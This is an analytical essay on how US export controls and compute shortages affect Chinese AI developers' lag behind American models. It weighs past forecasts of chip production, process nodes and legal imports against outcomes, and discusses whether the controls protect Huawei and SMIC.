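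The first effect of less compute may be a longer wait between models. Without overseas compute, Moonshot's Kimi K4 could be delayed until around the middle of 2027, a year after K3, according to a person familiar with the company's operations. A developer's lag grows between releases. If it is five months behind on release day, it will be 11 months behind just before its next release on a six-month schedule, or 17 months behind on a yearly one. Smaller updates reduce this growth, and the lag for China as a whole grows less because its developers release at different times.

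### What a lag of some months means

A lag of the same number of months now means a larger gap in ability than it did a few years ago. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. At these rates, a seven-month lag means a gap of about 8 points with reasoning models and 3.5 without. Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

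The lag can also shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average, but the average difference has again been 8 points. These averages imply that the frontier has advanced at about 24 points a year, well above the longer trend.

According to scaling01, the length of software task that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months. A model seven months behind can therefore handle tasks about 30% as long. If the best model can complete a task that takes a skilled person 24 hours, a model seven months behind can complete one that takes about seven hours. This falls to five hours for a nine-month lag and a little over one hour for a 17-month lag, which is the lag the formula gives for a tenfold compute gap.

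How much this delay matters depends on the use. A company that wants cheap help with routine coding loses little by using a seven-month-old model, but a developer that uses its models to build better ones loses more, because the delay also slows its next model.

### Does compute decide who leads?

The best argument that less compute delays AI models starts with the consistent lead of American models. Chinese developers have copied methods, distilled models and found efficient designs for three years without taking first place on the ECI. They also relied on foreign chips for most of that progress. Blablová and Rahman report that of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware. Copying and distillation also depend on someone else using the compute to develop the original methods and models.

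The argument against is that training compute poorly predicts which model is better. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, eight times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5 and about 120 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored 150 on the ECI, compared with Grok's 147 and Kimi's 145. American models had reached Kimi's score about seven months earlier, while the simple formula would put Kimi three years behind Grok. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but only an enormous error would remove the difference in compute.

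China's lag also has causes other than chips. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and Qian puts pay at Chinese companies at roughly an eighth of the American level. The lag has not clearly grown as export controls have tightened. In mid-2026, UK AISI found that open-weight models lagged in cyber capabilities by less than the six to ten months it had measured for earlier models. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea concludes from such progress that US technological supremacy in AI may not last.

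These comparisons are convincing evidence that the size of the final training run doesn't determine which model is better. They are much weaker evidence about total compute, because they leave out the experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning that made the final run possible, as well as the compute behind any model a developer distilled. Total compute probably matters a great deal, and the new US limits on rented chips will test how much. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Lin that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If Chinese developers keep pace after losing much of their rented compute and their access to American models' outputs, the case for compute as the deciding factor will be much weaker.

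## How past forecasts of the lag have fared

Since the United States introduced export controls in October 2022, analysts have tried to predict how far they would set China back. Their forecasts were fairly accurate about which processes Chinese factories could run, but less accurate about how many chips China would have, because analysts overlooked parts that Chinese companies had stockpiled or assumed that government policy would not change.

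Grunewald and Phenicie (2023) made one of the earliest attempts to forecast the lag in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, a report for IAPS. They offered few predictions of their own but posted 18 questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, projected the cost of the controls to Chinese developers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with a supporting compute forecast. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, projected Huawei's output through 2027 for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

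Most outcomes in the table are estimates. The first row gives a policy goal, which is not quite a forecast.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | October 2022 | Controls should keep China from making advanced logic at 16 nm and below | SMIC made 7 nm-class chips in volume in 2023 |
| Grunewald and Phenicie | December 2023 | 5 nm production without EUV may be possible, at much lower yield | SMIC's N+3 is in mass production, somewhere between 7 and 5 nm, with reported yields around 20% |
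| Scharre | March 2024 | Export-compliant chips make training about ten times as expensive by 2027 | 5 to 14 times for Nvidia's H20, depending on number format |
| Scharre | March 2024 | Developers without new hardware trail by two to three years | Chinese models trail by about four to nine months, with help from foreign chips |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 | About an eighth, including rented chips |
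| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025 | About 800,000 from Huawei alone |
| McGuire | December 2025 | Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026, or 2 million in an aggressive case | About 1.5 million |
| IFP | December 2025 | China's output is 1% to 2% of US output in 2026 | About 2.6% from Huawei alone |
| Grunewald | Early 2026 | Legal imports supply about 60% of the compute China acquires in 2026 | Probably 10% or less |

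### Process capability

SMIC passed the 16 nm threshold quickly. Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in September 2023, 11 months after the controls began and five years after TSMC reached volume production on an equivalent process. TSMC had also made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, so SMIC did not need a new technique.

Grunewald and Phenicie expected that factories could advance further without EUV, but only at a substantially lower yield. That forecast has held up, though analysts disagree on whether N+3 counts as a 5 nm process. The resolution of a Metaculus question on whether a Chinese factory will reach volume production at 5 nm before 2030 could therefore depend on who classifies the process.

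Another question is meant to avoid this problem. It asks whether a Chinese process will exceed 150 million transistors per square millimetre by 2027. But the density figure depends on the formula used. SMIC's N+3 process has 113 million by the Bohr metric and about 155 million by Huawei's method, so a forecaster could understand the process perfectly and still get the answer wrong by assuming the wrong formula would be used.

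### Production and uncounted stockpiles

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips for 2025 was the least accurate production forecast. Sources familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000, according to McGuire. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, far more than either forecast.

Definitions may explain part of the difference. An official who counted only what SMIC could make would have left out every Ascend with a TSMC die. US officials knew about those dies, since they had discussed them with CSIS. An even stricter count, limited to chips made entirely from Chinese parts, including HBM, would have been close to zero.

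Forecasters also misjudged when a memory shortage would limit chip production. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was scarce. The shortage came later than this estimate implies, because stockpiled foreign HBM kept Huawei's production going through 2025.

McGuire allowed for error in his volume forecast by including an aggressive case of 800,000 chips for 2025. He described this as double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis had forecast 805,000 three months earlier. Epoch AI's central estimate later matched the aggressive case, which McGuire had considered unlikely. The miss was smaller in computing power, because McGuire assumed that all 800,000 chips would be Ascend 910Cs, while Huawei also made weaker 910Bs. His aggressive case comes to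 about 630,000 H100e and his median case to 315,000, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000.

His main conclusion still held. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI's central estimate is just under 4%.

IFP made a similar mistake about stockpiles. It based its estimate of 1% to 2% on China's capacity to make dies and HBM. If all companies outside China produce about 34 million H100e in 2026, Huawei's 880,000 would be 2.6% of that. Excluding Huawei's chips with foreign HBM lowers the share to about 1.5%, which is within IFP's range. IFP was roughly right about Chinese manufacturing but underestimated how many chips Huawei would finish.

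*AI 2027* came close on China's share of the world's compute. It predicted that China would reach 12% with smuggled chips, older foreign chips and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of an eighth is almost the same, but about a third of that compute was rented abroad, a source the scenario did not list. Without rented chips, China's share would be closer to 8%. *AI 2027* also predicted that the world's total compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. That implies about 41 million at the end of 2026, while recent sales point to more than 50 million.

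### The tenfold penalty

Scharre made the tenfold cost penalty conditional on the controls staying at their 2024 threshold and being "maximally effective". Neither condition was met, because the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, the main compliant chip, in April 2025, and Chinese developers rented or smuggled chips far above the threshold.

The H20's price still gives a rough check. Chinese buyers paid about $82,000 per H100e for it. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and, by IFP's figures, is a third as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 4-bit ones, so it equals 2.3 H100s at 8 bits. That works out to about $17,600 per H100e, so the H20 is nearly five times as expensive for the same work. If developers can train with 4-bit numbers, which the H20 cannot process directly, the penalty rises to about 14 times. A tenfold penalty is reasonable for a developer that can only use compliant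 chips, and newer Nvidia chips should increase it in 2027.

Scharre's expected lag of two to three years looks much too long. He estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight to nine months. At that rate, algorithms alone would make up for a tenfold penalty in 3.3 halvings, or 27 to 30 months, which fits his range. But a restricted developer can also spend more each year. If its budget doubled every ten months, the rate Scharre gives for the largest training runs, it would reach the leader's starting point in about 15 months with both gains combined.

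That is still longer than the measured lags, probably in large part because Chinese developers use foreign chips and the outputs of American models. The short lags therefore do not show how far behind a developer would fall if the controls worked as Scharre assumed.

### Legal imports and policy reversals

Erich Grunewald's forecast for 2026 was reasonable when he made it. President Trump had said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy in January. The rules capped sales to China at half the number of chips shipped to US customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026), but that still allowed large exports.

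Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October, or about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $34,000 each, that would be about 71,000 chips. Reuters, as cited by Financial Express, reported that the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. If all ten buyers had received that many, the total would be 100,000, which is a similar number.

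Adding 71,000 to 100,000 H100e to Huawei's output puts the legal share at 7% to 10%. Sales in earlier quarters could raise that share somewhat, but smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese designers would lower it.

The Chinese government caused most of the shortfall. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise said in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. If the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong had entered the country, legal imports would have supplied about 43% of the total. Reaching 60% would have taken 1.3 million H200s.

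The same decision counts against McGuire's inference that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. When Washington then offered a much better chip, Beijing held most of the units at the border.

### How forecasters handled uncertainty

The Commerce Department's estimate, as McGuire reports it, is a single number, so readers can't tell whether 400,000 chips would have been a surprise. McGuire's two cases are more useful because they show that his conclusion would hold even if Huawei's output doubled, though he doesn't estimate how likely each case is. Epoch AI goes further by giving probability ranges for many of its inputs, which reveals its weakest assumptions, such as the share of smuggled chips that investigators detect.

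Scharre stated his conditions clearly but gave no probability that they would hold, so his tenfold figure is hard to prove wrong. A reader who missed the conditions would have overestimated the lag. The Metaculus questions, by contrast, require definite answers by fixed dates, and forecasters can assign a probability to each. However, the disputed density of N+3 shows how much the answers can depend on the wording.

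None of these methods deals well with policy. Forecasters can base a range for SMIC's yield on the physics of the process and other factories' experience, but they have little comparable evidence on whether Beijing will let a shipment in. Separate forecasts for each likely policy would have been more informative than one figure for legal imports. IFP did this for H200 exports, estimating a US compute advantage of 21 to 49 times without exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times with unrestricted sales. The ranges do not overlap, so the choice of policy affected the result more than IFP's other assumptions did.

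### Do export controls help Chinese chipmakers?

People also dispute whether the controls lengthen China's lag at all. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes the best-known case that they could shorten it. In *I take full responsibility*, his statement to members of Congress on 1 December 2026, he argued that restrictions on US suppliers can give Huawei "a protected home market to build scale", and that Huawei could then develop rival technologies and standards and spread them abroad. He compared this with 5G, where in his view the United States gave up its lead in infrastructure to China.

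Huang told Congress that national security must set the boundaries of what companies may sell, and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. But he objects to leaving the rest of the Chinese market to Huawei. In October 2025 he said Nvidia's share of that market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. More recently he called the restrictions a mistake that is "hard to unwind", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*.

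Chinese commentators describe a similar mechanism and welcome it. A November editorial in the state newspaper Global Times (2026) argued that years of controls had sped up China's efforts to build its own AI industry. Chinese chipmakers put the profits from growing demand into research. The editorial cites SMIC's third-quarter results, in which net profit rose 123% from a year earlier and research and development spending was $258 million. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, expects US politics to weaken Nvidia as well. In *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), he says that stricter compliance may lead the company to restrict itself and gradually lose its edge.

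McGuire and IFP reply that China lacks manufacturing capacity, not customers. McGuire argues that controls on chipmaking equipment have left SMIC stuck at 7 nm, so Huawei cannot improve its chips much or make enough of them. He points out that Huawei's new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is slower than its predecessor, the 910C. He says this may be a sign that SMIC struggles to make large, fast chips and that TSMC made most of the earlier dies. Huawei's move to smaller dies, which have higher yields, is consistent with that interpretation.

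IFP adds that American chips would mostly go to customers whom Huawei cannot supply. It also expected Beijing to keep up demand for domestic chips through procurement rules and import restrictions, whatever Washington did. Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports this forecast. If China protects its own chipmakers anyway, US controls add less protection than Huang suggests. But the two policies are partly linked, because fear of another US cutoff gives Beijing a reason to keep foreign chips out.

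The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Limits on chip sales remove Huawei's strongest competitor, while limits on equipment restrict how far Huawei's suppliers can respond. Huang could be right about the effect of the sales limits and McGuire about the effect of the equipment limits.

### Investment, capacity and yield since 2022

Investment has risen, which fits Huang's argument. Huawei became the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, and in 2023 the Chinese government reportedly planned a new $41 billion chip fund. But some of the equipment purchases were stockpiling ahead of further controls, and the national push began before the 2022 rules. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 named semiconductors as one of seven technology priorities, although Huawei had lost access to TSMC by then.

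State money also matters more than the cycle of profits and research that Global Times describes. SMIC would take about 40 years to spend $41 billion on research at its third-quarter rate. Its profits are also a poor measure of its progress in advanced chips, since much of its recent growth came from simpler parts.

The evidence on capacity is too contradictory to favour either side. Between late 2024 and early 2026, SMIC's 7 nm output either more than doubled or hardly grew, depending on whether SemiAnalysis or Nikkei's sources are right.

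Reported yields show little improvement. CSIS's figures for the Ascend 910B and TrendForce's later estimate for N+3 are both about 20%. But N+3 is a newer process and harder to run, so SMIC may have learned a good deal even if yields haven't changed.

SMIC's lag behind TSMC in process technology seems to be growing. SMIC reached 7 nm five years after TSMC. Its next process, N+4, should be about as dense as the one TSMC used for Apple's chips in 2020. Epoch AI expects N+4 to arrive in 2028, which would put SMIC about eight years behind at that density. This supports McGuire's view, because demand from Chinese chip designers has grown over the same period.

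The December 2024 controls gave Chinese memory makers a nearly captive market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with high prices and desperate customers. CXMT did progress to early HBM3E production, but even with this strong incentive to learn, its yields were still poor almost two years later.

Huang has also said that China has no shortage of chips. In May 2026, Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* quoted him as saying that Huawei was flourishing in Nvidia's absence. Huawei did have a record year, but it could not meet domestic demand, and it raised prices steeply, which buyers with enough chips would not have accepted. Even with protection from Nvidia, Huawei expected only about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, roughly what Nvidia takes in from all its products every nine or ten days.

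The comparison with 5G also has a weakness. Huawei built its telecommunications business while TSMC could still make its chips, but for AI chips it has to rely on SMIC, so winning customers does not automatically give it more products to sell. Huang's argument is more persuasive over a longer period, in which demand from those customers helps Chinese toolmakers replace the foreign machines SMIC cannot buy.

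### An observation that would separate the two views

The clearest test would be a sudden rise in demand for Chinese chips with no change in the supply of foreign machines. The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips comes close, because it is pushing Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance to shift spending from Nvidia to domestic suppliers.

If a lack of protection is holding Chinese chipmakers back, the number of working dies and memory stacks should rise faster in 2027 and 2028 than forecasters expected before the rule, and Chinese-made machines should produce much of the increase. If manufacturing is the limit, output should stay near its earlier path, and the extra money should mainly lengthen waiting lists and raise prices. Revenue and market share don't show which explanation is right, because both can rise when Huawei sells the same number of chips at higher prices in a market without Nvidia.

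If Congress passes the MATCH Act and it stops ASML from servicing SMIC's machines, output could fall even while the protected market encourages Chinese companies to invest. Output alone would then not show whether protection had encouraged investment, so analysts would have to compare factories that lost servicing with those that kept it, or look at stages such as packaging, where China depends less on restricted equipment.
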